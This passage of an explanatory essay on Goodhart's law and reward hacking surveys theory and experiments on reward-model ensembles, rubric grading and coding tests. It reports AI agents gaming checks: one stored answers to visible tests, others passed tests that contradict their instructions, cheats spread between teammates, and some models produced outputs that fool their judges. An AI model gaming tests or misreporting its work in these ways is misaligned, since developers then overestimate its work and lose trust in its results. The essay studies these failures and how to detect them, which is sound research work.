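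The definition is very strict, as its inventors acknowledge. It takes into account even policies that a dishwashing robot is unlikely to discover, such as one that would solve climate change while washing the dishes badly. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) adds that we cannot tell whether a trained policy does good or harm just from knowing that a pair of rewards is hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a more practical definition for proxies that correlate with the true reward under some ordinary base policy. Reward hacking then means that optimizing the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. If the base policy in the budget example produced the division 6, 3, 2 and 1, optimizing *a*, *b* and *c* alone would count as reward hacking, but optimizing them with *d* at least 1 would not, because the value would rise from 3.58 to 3.90.

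### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Leaving something out is only one way for a proxy to fail. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four.

*Regressional* Goodhart occurs when a metric equals the goal plus a random error, because the options with the highest scores tend to be those with lucky errors. If the goal and the error are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, an option that scores ten points above average is, on average, only five points above average on the goal. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse* points out that choosing the highest score is still the best strategy in that case.

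Picking the option with the highest estimated value can be a bad strategy when some options are harder to judge than others. In one of Arbital's examples, five options are each worth $10, with errors of around $2 in the estimates, and five others each lose $20, with errors of around $100. Anyone who picks the highest estimate will choose one of the losing options about nine times out of ten.

The effect of optimizing a metric also depends on how its errors are distributed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing the metric further is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that which form applies depends on how common extreme errors are. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that errors are independent of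 the goal. If extreme values of both are rare, the dependence doesn't change the nature of the effect. But they give an example in which extreme errors are much more common than extreme values of the goal, and too much optimization does harm. Averaging several metrics reduces ordinary errors, but if one of them occasionally has enormous errors, so will the average.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when a relationship that holds in ordinary cases breaks down in unusual ones. An instrument may measure wind speed accurately up to its design limit and read too low beyond it. Reward models have the same problem with answers unlike those the raters saw.

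*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the metric without changing what it indicates. The tidier map that Republicans proposed for Pennsylvania in 2018 is an example, because by Duchin's count the better shapes did not change how many districts Democrats would win.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with a goal of its own. Ohio's commission needed more Democratic-leaning districts on paper, so it drew districts that were just above 50% Democratic. An adversary can also make the other three effects worse, for example by looking for the options where the metric is least accurate.

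Manheim and Garrabrant model a single metric and say only that several metrics and restrictions follow similar dynamics. That is plausible for noise and extreme cases, but they don't say how much harder a second metric makes the adversary's task.

### Paying for the measurable task

Economists have studied the problem of a missing attribute in employment contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, consider a homeowner who hires a contractor to remodel a house. She can measure whether he finishes on time but not how careful he is, and without care the job is worthless. He enjoys working up to a point, so for a fixed wage he will put in some hours and divide them as she asks. Any bonus for punctuality makes an hour spent on speed worth more to him than an hour spent on care, so he neglects care entirely. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though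 she values punctuality and can measure it.

Their result for teachers is less extreme. A school can test basic skills but not creative thinking. If the tests are exact and teachers do some of both kinds of teaching anyway, the best bonus for each unit of basic skills is

Bonus = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *C*₁₂ ÷ *C*₂₂

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the school of a little more effort on basic skills and on creative thinking. *C*₂₂ is how quickly effort on creative thinking gets harder for the teacher as she does more of it. *C*₁₂ is how much harder effort on one task gets as she does more of the other. Suppose *B*₁ and *B*₂ are both 1 and *C*₂₂ is 2. If the tasks compete for the teacher's time, so that *C*₁₂ is 1, the best bonus is 0.5. If teaching one makes the other easier, so that *C*₁₂ is −1, the best bonus rises to 1.5. Rewarding the measurable task is therefore a good idea when the same effort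 also helps the unmeasured one.

An employer can also limit what workers do instead of paying them to do the right thing. Holmstrom and Milgrom call constraints "substitutes for performance incentives", and they expect the strictest limits where performance is hardest to measure. For example, a salesperson on commission can have more freedom during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. They also recommend putting the easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another, so that a bonus for the first job doesn't draw effort away from the second.

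Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply this theory to AI training. In their model, a share λ of an AI agent's behavior responds to the evaluation, and the rest follows the designer's goals as the agent has absorbed them in training. They calculate a distortion index for each attribute:

Index for a measured attribute = λ × *r* ÷ *w* + (1 − λ)

Index for an unmeasured attribute = 1 − λ

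Here *r* is the attribute's weight in the evaluation and *w* is its true weight. In the budget example, with *d* unmeasured and the other weights correct, a λ of 0.9 leaves *d* with 0.39 units and gives a true value of 3.11. With a λ of 0.5, *d* gets 1.71 units and the true value is 4.24, close to the maximum. A fairly small concern for the real goal makes a large difference here because the first few units of a neglected attribute add the most value.

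Wang and Huang conclude that a measured attribute suffers if its weight in the evaluation is too low. This is broadly right, but whether an attribute suffers depends on how its index compares with the others, not on whether it falls below 1, as they claim. If *a*, *b* and *c* each had an index of 0.91 and *d* had 0.1, the first three would each get about 3.86 units, more than their ideal share of three units each.

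Wang and Huang also argue that the problem grows as developers give agents more tools, because each pair of tools can interact in ways that need checking. If every pair interacts, ten tools create 55 things to check and 100 tools create 5,050. Five checks per tool would cover 91% of them with ten tools and 10% with 100. These percentages are a poor guide to how much harm to expect, because they count every interaction as equally important and because, as Wang and Huang accept, effort on attributes the evaluation covers can also improve related ones it doesn't measure.

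Their claim that one overall score cannot solve the problem is weaker. They reason that a single number gives the agent only one dimension of feedback, but ln *a* + ln *b* + ln *c* + ln *d* is a single number, and maximizing it produces the ideal division. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) likewise notes that one score can rank outcomes perfectly. The danger arises when the score omits information or gets it wrong and an optimizer can exploit the error.

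### What a resistant set of metrics needs

An optimizer can hurt the true value by moving resources from an attribute that the metrics omit to one that they count. It can also move them from a real attribute to something that only looks like it. A set of metrics that blocks both moves has to meet two conditions:

1. **Coverage.** The metrics cover every valued attribute that the optimizer could trade away.
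2. **Fidelity.** No metric can rise unless the thing it measures rises too.

If both conditions hold and every metric has a threshold, then any option that passes is worth at least as much as one that sits exactly at every threshold, even if the optimizer has a private goal like a mapmaker's. Suppose each of the four attributes must be at least 2. That uses eight units and leaves four, which the optimizer could use entirely for its own goal. The true value would still be at least 2.77, but without the threshold on *d* it could fall to −2.53.

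Higher thresholds leave less slack. With a threshold of 3 for each attribute, only the ideal division passes, and no division passes above 3. Alexeev and Mixon's impossibility theorem describes a similar limit for maps.

Leaving an attribute out of the objective does little damage if that attribute can't fall very low, or if effort on the measured attributes also improves it. But covering every attribute doesn't guarantee a good result when the objective is a weighted sum. The cleaning robot whose proxy gave every room one point could still choose the attic and bedroom over a more valuable kitchen.

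Fidelity matters because a constraint that an optimizer can pretend to meet may be worse than none. Suppose the metric for *d* adds up the real attribute and an imitation of it, and one unit of the resource produces five units of imitation. The optimizer can then meet the threshold of 1 with 0.01 units of *d* and about 0.2 units of the resource used on imitation. The true value is −0.50, slightly lower than the −0.45 without any constraint, because the resource used on imitation adds no true value.

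But requiring fidelity is stricter than necessary. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, describe a student who can cheat on a test, copy homework answers from the internet, or study, which improves both scores. Suppose an hour of studying adds two points to each score, while an hour of cheating or copying adds three points to one of them. If only the test counts, cheating adds more points than studying. If both scores count equally, studying adds four points an hour and cheating or copying adds three, so studying is the best choice even though the student can game each score separately. In this example, no other choice beats studying as long as neither score has more than twice the weight of the other.

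If cheating and copying each added five points an hour, no weights would work. The student could replace an hour of studying with 24 minutes of cheating and 24 minutes of copying, get the same two scores and save 12 minutes. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, in general, an evaluator can design a rule that rewards the intended effort exactly when the agent has no way to get results at least as good with less total effort. They also show that if any reasonable rule works, a simple weighted sum does. The second condition can therefore be loosened to allow faking a metric, as long as faking the whole set takes more effort than doing the real work.

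### When another metric helps

A new metric helps most if whatever fools the existing ones does not fool it. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) calculates this for an AI agent that reports its own successes to several checkers. If checker *k* detects a false claim with probability *s*ₖ, and the checkers make their mistakes independently, then the share of claims that the agent can profitably falsify is at most

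(1 − *s*₁) × (1 − *s*₂) × … × (1 − *s*ₖ)

Three checkers that each catch 60% of false claims would together miss only 6.4% if their errors were independent, but 40% if they all missed the same claims. The bound also assumes that the penalty for a detected false claim is at least as large as the gain from an undetected one.

More metrics of the same kind do little, like the five shape scores in Pennsylvania, none of which depends on votes.

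Evaluating the same thing repeatedly can help where no single evaluation would. If gaming a one-time test costs less than improving, nobody has a reason to improve. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (2026) shows that repeated evaluation lowers the effective cost of improving to

(1 − βγ) × cost of improving

where β and γ are fractions that reflect how much the agent cares about the future and how long an improvement lasts. If improving costs 5, gaming costs 2 and both fractions are 0.9, the effective cost is 0.95. Real improvement becomes the cheaper option over time, provided that gaming has to start again at each evaluation.

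All of these results take the accuracy of the metrics as given. Wang and Huang conjecture that a sufficiently capable agent would find it worthwhile to make its work harder to evaluate, and that adding checks might then no longer be enough. Their argument is only partial and depends on assumptions about how much effort this would take. If they are right, the same set of metrics may resist one optimizer but fail against a stronger one.

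## What happens when AI models are trained on several rewards

Theory can show that a set of metrics has a weakness, but not whether a real optimizer will find it. AI researchers have tested several ways of combining metrics: pooling many estimates of one quality, adding up scores for different qualities, setting a threshold for each, grading against a checklist, and running programs against tests. Because they can rarely measure the intent directly, most judge the trained model with something not used in training, such as a larger reward model, a panel of other AI systems or a hidden set of tests.

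### Pooling several reward models

A *reward-model ensemble* is a group of reward models that all score the same answer. (It is unrelated to the ensembles of neutral maps in redistricting.) The members estimate the same quality, and the hope is that they make different mistakes. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five reward models on identical data with different random seeds and compared three ways of combining their scores. One takes the mean, another takes the lowest score, and the last subtracts a penalty for disagreement:

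Score = mean − λ × variance

Suppose λ is 0.5 and an optimizer has to choose among three answers:

| Answer | Five scores | True value | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 0.5 × variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 9 | 1 | 2.6 | 1 | −2.5 |
| Fools all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Averaging shrinks the faulty model's error from eight points to 1.6, but that is still enough to rank the answer it overrates above the good one. If the faulty model had scored that answer 5 instead of 9, the mean would have been 1.8 and the good answer would have ranked higher. The minimum and the penalty rank the overrated answer below the good one however large the error is, but none of these methods helps with the answer that all five models overrate.

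Coste and colleagues used a much larger reward model in place of human raters, both to label the training data and to judge the final answers. In some runs, they also flipped a quarter of the labels, because human raters often disagree. In one test, the optimizer generated up to 12,500 answers to each prompt and kept the highest-scoring one. Compared with using a single reward model, pooling several improved the final quality by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, though, using the mean eventually led to worse answers, while using the minimum or the penalty did not.

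The ensembles were less effective under reinforcement learning. Taking the minimum score and penalizing disagreement reduced the problem, but preventing it also required a small penalty for drifting from the original model. With a single reward model, that penalty had to be 20 times as large, which noticeably lowered quality.

The setup was favorable in one respect because the same large model labeled the data and judged the results. The labels therefore contained random mistakes but no consistent bias, such as a human rater's preference for long answers. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues used human preferences for two of their three tasks and reached a less optimistic conclusion.

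They trained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed. They then turned each one into a reward model five times, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 reward models per task and size. All 25 were about equally accurate on answers like those in the training data, but they often disagreed about answers that an optimizer had selected. When two reward models built on different language models each picked the best of 16 answers, their picks differed more than half the time.

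Reward models that start from the same network tend to share its mistakes, so an ensemble of five that start from separate networks should work better, and in one test it did by a small margin. An optimizer used the reward models to pick the best of many summaries of a Reddit post, and a larger reward model compared that pick with an ordinary summary. The pick won 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with five that shared a starting network, and 90% with five that did not.

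### Mistakes that every member makes

Even the most varied ensembles still made some mistakes. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, the share of its answers written as lists rose to about 50%. Only about 8% of answers in the human comparisons were lists, and raters had preferred them no more often than they rejected them. A second model's summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and it copied longer passages from the original. A third model, trained to write summaries consistent with the source, made them shorter and left out numbers, which left fewer specific claims that could be wrong.

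The ensembles missed these changes because their reward models scored them similarly. Reward models trained on the same comparisons can differ on borderline answers and still extrapolate the same way to answers unlike any in the data. Disagreement is then low where the scores are least reliable, so neither taking the minimum score nor penalizing variance lowers the reward much. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes disagreement as "blind to an error shared by all judges". *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble with a shared bias grows, the trained model approaches the one favored by the biased average.

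A formula in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) makes it possible to calculate how much a crowd of similar judges is worth. If *m* judges are equally accurate and each pair's errors have a correlation of η, then the panel is as informative as this many independent judges:

Effective number = *m* ÷ (1 + η(*m* − 1))

If the correlation between judges is 0.5, five judges provide as much information as 1.7 independent ones, and a hundred provide as much as 1.98. Adding more judges can never raise the total above two. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine language models carried about as much independent information as two. By this formula, the correlation between them would be about 0.44.

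Even this calculation is too optimistic, because it describes errors on ordinary answers, while optimization favors answers that the whole panel misjudges. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a model on grade-school math problems, using other models' evaluations of its solutions as the reward. With several evaluators, the reward rose more smoothly than with one, and accuracy improved at first. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, as it had with a single evaluator. The model had learned ways of writing solutions that all the evaluators rated highly.

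### Adding up different rewards

Rewarding different qualities separately partly avoids this problem, because an answer that exploits a flaw in the accuracy measure may not raise its clarity score. But somebody has to weight the rewards, and the training algorithm can change how much each one counts without anyone noticing. GRPO, a popular algorithm, generates a group of answers to the same prompt, adds up each answer's rewards, and reinforces the answers whose totals are above the group's average. *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows that this favors whichever reward varies most.

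Suppose accuracy and readability are unrelated, and that within a group the readability scores have a standard deviation of 3 and the accuracy scores have one of 1. The total then has a correlation of 0.95 with readability and only 0.32 with accuracy, although the designer gave both a weight of one. *MO-GRPO* divides each reward by its standard deviation before adding them, which makes both correlations 0.71. This gives each reward the same influence, so a designer who cares more about accuracy still has to give it a larger weight.

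A difference in difficulty can have a similar effect. *COPO* (2025) describes a model that receives one reward for a correct answer and another for the right format. Formatting is much easier to learn, so the model quickly gets the format right and neglects the reasoning. Soon all its answers to a prompt earn the same reward, and learning stalls because the algorithm relies on differences between those rewards.

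### Setting a threshold for each reward

A fixed weight also keeps rewarding increases in a quality long after they stop being useful. Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, instead gave each reward a target. They trained GPT-2, a small early language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely a reply's wording matched a reference reply, and the other whether the two replies had the same purpose, such as asking a question. The researchers judged quality by averaging several other automatic measures of how good and how varied the wording was.

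They chose the thresholds in three steps:

1. Train models on each reward separately and record the quality score along the way. In both cases it rose at first and then fell.
2. Fit a curved surface that predicts the quality score from the two rewards together.
3. Use the two reward values at the surface's highest point as the thresholds.

The joint step matters because the two rewards are correlated, so raising one also changes the other. Thresholds taken from the surface worked better than thresholds set at each reward's separate turning point.

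Training then maximized

Closeness to the original model + *μ*₁ × (*R*₁ − *θ*₁) + *μ*₂ × (*R*₂ − *θ*₂)

where each *R* is a reward and each *θ* is its threshold. The algorithm adjusts the weights *μ* as it goes. While a reward is below its threshold its weight rises, and once the reward is above the threshold the weight falls. In the best-performing version the weight could become negative, which pushed an excessive reward back down. A version that treated the thresholds only as minimums let the purpose score drift past its target and finished slightly behind. Both beat ordinary training with fixed weights, even though the researchers had given each method the same number of trial runs. When they trained for three times as long, the version with exact targets also held up better than fixed weights.

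Lowering the thresholds by 10% made quality rise faster but level off at a lower value. Raising them by 10% reduced quality, because the model kept optimizing both rewards beyond the point where they were useful. Similarly, in the budget example, setting the threshold too high for one attribute took resources from the others.

This method needs some access to the true goal, as Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge, because finding a proxy's turning point requires seeing quality fall. They showed that a search could adjust the thresholds during a single training run, but this still required measuring the quality score repeatedly. Their test used only two rewards, and their measure of quality was itself a set of proxies.

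More recent work on constrained training mostly uses thresholds as minimum requirements, as *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) defines them. *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) required its models to follow two formatting rules 99% of the time, but set its other thresholds according to each model's size because a weak model might be unable to meet a strict one. The models met every threshold on the training problems but did slightly worse on new ones, where the constraints held only approximately.

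Setting the threshold also means deciding how much of one goal to give up for another. In *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025), loosening the limit on harmful content made a model score higher for helpfulness and lower for harmlessness. Learned models produced both scores, so the comparison could not show whether the trained model had learned only to look harmless. A minimum requirement keeps a quality from being lost entirely, but unlike an exact target, it does not stop the model from overdoing that quality.

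### Grading with a checklist

Developers can also break quality into many small requirements. A *rubric* is a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one prompt. A language model checks an answer against the list, and the reward is the weight of the criteria the answer meets divided by the total weight. If three criteria have weights of 5, 3 and 2, an answer that meets the first and last gets 0.7. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that checking a math answer against a known solution is the special case of a rubric with one item. Rubrics extend this kind of training to questions in medicine or science that have no single correct answer.

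A rubric can fail either of the two conditions for a resistant set of metrics. It fails on fidelity when the grader gives credit for an item that the answer does not satisfy, and on coverage when the list leaves out something important. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured both kinds of failure in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*.

They trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on about 12,500 medical and 19,800 science prompts. Some runs used a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger and more expensive one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies then graded the same answers with the same rubrics, but never took part in training. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the items that the model had just begun to get credit for:

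Exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three panelists reject ÷ weight of all new credits

| Subject | Weak grader, first check | Weak grader, last check | Strong grader, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

The real rates are probably higher, because a credit counts as wrong only if the panel is unanimous. In the medical runs with the weak grader, models two and four times as large showed the same pattern.

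A grader's accuracy on ordinary answers is a poor guide to how well it will work as a reward, because training reinforces whatever answers benefit from its mistakes. The weak grader seemed tolerable before training. On the untrained model's medical answers, it agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of items and gave undeserved credit in only about 10% of its judgments.

In about 36% of the roughly 53,000 mistakes, the grader accepted an answer that covered only some parts of a multi-part item. In 35%, it gave credit for something the answer had implied or left out, and in the rest it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The strong grader made about a seventh as many mistakes, of the same kinds and in nearly the same proportions.

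Mahmoud and colleagues also found a way to tell, without using the panel, when the weak grader had stopped helping. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then compared how likely it was to write those answers with and without the rubric. The two likelihoods get closer as the model learns the rubrics' criteria. They were closest within 100 training steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weak grader's own score didn't show when to stop, because it kept rising until the end of training or close to it.

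### What the rubrics left out

A better grader reduces the first kind of failure but cannot add anything to the list. Mahmoud and colleagues compared the original model with the one trained on medical prompts under the strong grader. When the three panelists used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts. When they judged overall quality without the rubrics, the same three preferred the original model on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, their ratings without the rubrics changed as follows:

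| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall quality | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that items rewarding an answer for including a fact, a warning or a format made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight. Items that require the grader to check a claim or confirm that something is absent made up 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion items that the model satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the other items it satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers became longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

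This imbalance is hard to avoid. Nobody can list every way an answer might mislead or ramble, even though an expert can list ten facts that a good one should mention. But the evidence that the imbalance caused the decline is only correlational, because Mahmoud and colleagues did not retrain the model with more weight on accuracy. They also ran each configuration only once.

The panelists had no rubric and may have judged poorly, but a bias toward long answers cannot explain why they preferred the original model, because the trained model's answers were longer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists that bias among several known in AI judges, along with a preference for flattery and for answers that include praise of their own quality.

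On HealthBench, a medical test with rubrics written by physicians, the model trained under the strong grader kept improving to the end, while the one trained under the weak grader peaked early and then lost a quarter of its gain. HealthBench can therefore detect bad grading. But inclusion items also make up 76% of its weight, so it misses much of what the training rubrics miss, and a rising HealthBench score doesn't show that the panel was wrong to prefer the original model.

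Models can also fool an independent judge. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) compared ordinary AI judges with judges that reason step by step before scoring. Models trained with the reasoning judges scored well with a separate, stronger judge because they had learned to produce deceptive outputs, which also earned high scores on a popular public benchmark. Agreement between a training judge and an outside one is good evidence only if the two have different weaknesses.

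### Visible and hidden tests for programs

A developer who asks an AI agent for a large program often cannot read all the code, and relies on a suite of tests instead. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measures how far agents can satisfy such a suite without producing working software. It has 30 tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel, each with a full written description and two sets of tests. The agent can see and run the first set, which checks features one at a time. The second set is hidden and checks the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test might do both in one query.

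Gap = share of visible tests passed − share of hidden tests passed

The hidden tests added no requirements beyond the written description, and a reference program for each task passed both sets.

Nearly every agent passed almost all the visible tests, whatever the quality of its program. The gap was larger for weaker models and tended to grow with the size of the task. At the 90th percentile, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in lines of code, although size was only a rough predictor. Claude Code had gaps of 43 to 48 points under all three search strategies the researchers tried.

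In the most extreme case, an agent had to write a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions a machine can run. It produced a table of stored answers to the visible tests, and the table passed 97% of those tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, the agent had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search procedure kept whichever candidate scored higher on the visible tests, so it discarded the real compiler.

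Such deliberate tricks were rare. More often, an agent wrote separate code for each feature and never made the pieces work together. For this reason, one database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones. It is debatable whether this is reward hacking or just poor programming. *Countdown-Code* (2026) argues that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking, and uses a monitor to inspect the code before counting a case as such. In either case, a developer who relies on the visible score will overestimate how well the code works.

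Adding visible tests for combinations of features helped in some tasks but not others. For the database, it cut the average gap from 35 points to nine. For the compiler, the gap grew by 25 points as the agent struggled to satisfy more tests that required conflicting changes to closely connected code. More coverage helps an agent that can do the work but otherwise has no incentive to. When the work is too hard, extra tests may just give the agent more targets to satisfy separately.

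Hidden tests are also limited as a way to detect gaming. *EvilGenie* (2025) found that some agents gamed the tests and still failed some of the visible ones, so a study that examines only successful programs will miss them. On clearly specified problems, though, no outright hack passed every hidden test, so hidden tests are a useful first filter.

### Tests that only a rule-breaker can pass

Researchers can distinguish cheating from poor programming more directly by making honest success impossible. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests for existing programming tasks to contradict the written descriptions. In one version they changed a single expected result, and in another they added a test that conflicted with an existing one. They told the agent to follow the description and, in the main experiments, to stop and explain if the tests were wrong, so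 any program that passed had broken the instructions.

OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks with one altered result when they involved fixing bugs in large software projects, but only 2.9% when they were short, self-contained problems. With conflicting tests, it passed 54% of the project tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed about 50% of those and OpenAI's o3 passed 49%. These are models from 2025, so the rates say little about current ones. The effects of changing the conditions are probably more durable:

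- **Instructions.** On short problems with conflicting tests, GPT-5's rate fell from 92% under a loose prompt to 1% under the strictest one. The same change lowered o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. On the large projects, the wording made much less difference.
- **Access to the tests.** Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also made agents worse at the original, honest tasks. Letting them read the tests without changing them preserved honest performance and prevented some of the cheating.
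- **A way out.** When an agent could flag a faulty task for a human and stop, GPT-5's rate on the large projects fell from 54% to 9%, and o3's fell from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 changed much less.
- **Repeated attempts.** Letting agents try again after a failure raised their average success on honest tasks from 80% to 83%, and their cheating from 33% to 38%.

The option to stop gives the agent an acceptable outcome other than a passing score, without adding a metric. Zhong and colleagues also tried AI monitors that read the agents' work. The monitors caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on short problems but only 42% to 65% on large projects, where developers need them most.

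### When a teammate's cheat passes

Agents increasingly work in teams and read each other's code, so one flaw in a test can affect several of them. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, using short problems from *ImpossibleBench* that each had one faulty test. Every agent was told not to get around the tests and to report any task it could not complete. Vaid did not train any of the models, so differences in behavior came from what the agents read. Most experiments used one OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna.

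Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record, which listed each teammate's code and marked it as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round the record was empty, yet 33% cheated. The cause was one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave this sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Without it, only four of 68 team members with an empty record cheated. Agents could infer from the sentence which of the two standards the system checked, even though it did not permit cheating and the rule against cheating was still there.

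Once an accepted cheat appeared in the record, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. A single example raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86% and GPT-5.6 Terra's from 17% to 58%. The effect is not universal, since Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. However, Vaid tested only one Anthropic model and notes that in another study an earlier one, Claude Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did.

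Vaid considers two explanations. An accepted cheat may act as permission, or it may show an agent a method that works. The evidence supports both. The sentence about acceptance contained no code, so it could not have taught agents a method. When a line was added saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68% even though the code was the same, but 68% is still high. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. The reviewer was an accurate additional metric, but the record it left still showed other agents how to pass the visible test.

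The cheating carried over to a new problem within the same conversation. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70% cheated again when the record was empty, compared with 32% of agents that had not. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the baseline.

Cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, planted one cheater in each network, and showed every agent the code of six neighbors. The share of cheaters rose from 11% in the first round after the cheat to 30% three rounds later. It was 44% among agents with a cheating neighbor and 2% among the others. But all 3,055 agents followed the rule on the next problem, so the cheating did not persist.

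A warning from an honest teammate worked well only if it came early. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the record had not labeled the cheat, compared with 82% if the record had accepted it. Vaid recommends that a system accept code only after it passes hidden tests, which would prevent the false approvals in these experiments if the hidden tests are correct. Every task had a faulty test that no honest program could pass, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so the percentages do not show how often teams cheat in ordinary work.

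### Metrics and what they missed

The table lists properties that the metrics in these experiments did not capture, and what happened to them.

| Metric | Unmeasured feature | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of reward models for helpfulness (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Whether a list suits the question | About 50% of answers became lists, compared with 8% in the human comparisons |
| Ensemble of reward models for summaries (Eisenstein and colleagues) | Brevity | Summaries doubled in length |
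| Several AI evaluators of math solutions (*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*) | Whether the answer is correct | Reward kept rising while accuracy fell |
| Similarity to a reference reply in wording and purpose (Moskovitz and colleagues) | Quality and variety of the wording | Quality fell once either reward passed its turning point |
| Rubric with a weak grader (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Whether the answer really satisfies the item | The panel rejected 65% of new credits in medicine and 75% in science by the end |
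| Rubric with a strong grader (Mahmoud and colleagues) | Accuracy, relevance and conciseness | Judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4% of medical prompts |
| Visible tests of single features (Zhao and colleagues) | Whether the features work together | One database passed 100% of visible tests and 35% of hidden ones |
| Visible tests of a compiler (Zhao and colleagues) | Whether it can compile new programs | 97% of visible tests passed and 0% of hidden ones |
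| Tests that contradict the description (Zhong and colleagues) | Obedience to the description | GPT-5 passed 76% of large-project tasks with one altered result |
| Visible tests with a shared record (Vaid) | Obedience to the rule against cheating | 94% cheated after seeing an accepted cheat, compared with 4% who saw only honest work |

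## Which lessons carry over to reward design

Two safeguards in redistricting worked better than adding another metric. One compares a map with neutral maps, and the other has a court examine how the mapmaker made the choices the metrics left open. Both have counterparts in AI training, but the counterparts have different guarantees and weak points.

### A reference model in place of neutral maps

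Neutral maps show what a mapmaker would draw without looking at votes. The closest thing in AI training is a *reference model*, usually a copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning, which shows how the model behaved before the reward influenced it. Courts use neutral maps to examine a map that is already finished, while developers use the reference model during training to keep the new model close to it.

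Their standard tool is the *KL penalty*, named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler. Training maximizes

Average reward − λ × average of ln(new probability ÷ reference probability)

where both averages are over the new model's answers and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible model under this objective multiplies each answer's reference probability by e^(reward ÷ λ) and then rescales the results to add up to 100%.

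Suppose the reference model gives a sensible answer 99.9% of the time and gibberish 0.1%, and a faulty reward model scores the sensible answer 2 and the gibberish 8. The best model under the objective then produces gibberish 2% of the time if λ is 2, 29% if λ is 1, and over 99% if λ is 0.5. The penalty protects against a mistake in the reward only if λ is large enough for the size of that mistake, which the developer doesn't know in advance.

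*Correlated Proxies* gives a guarantee that depends on how closely the proxy tracks the true reward under the reference policy. In one of its examples, a traffic simulation has a few self-driving cars among human drivers. When all the cars drive roughly as people do, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so average speed is a reasonable proxy. A program trained on average speed alone made its cars block the on-ramps, so highway traffic moved freely while drivers stuck on the ramps waited indefinitely. The correlation failed because human drivers almost never create this situation.

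If *r* is the correlation under the reference policy, then for any new policy that does nothing the reference policy never does,

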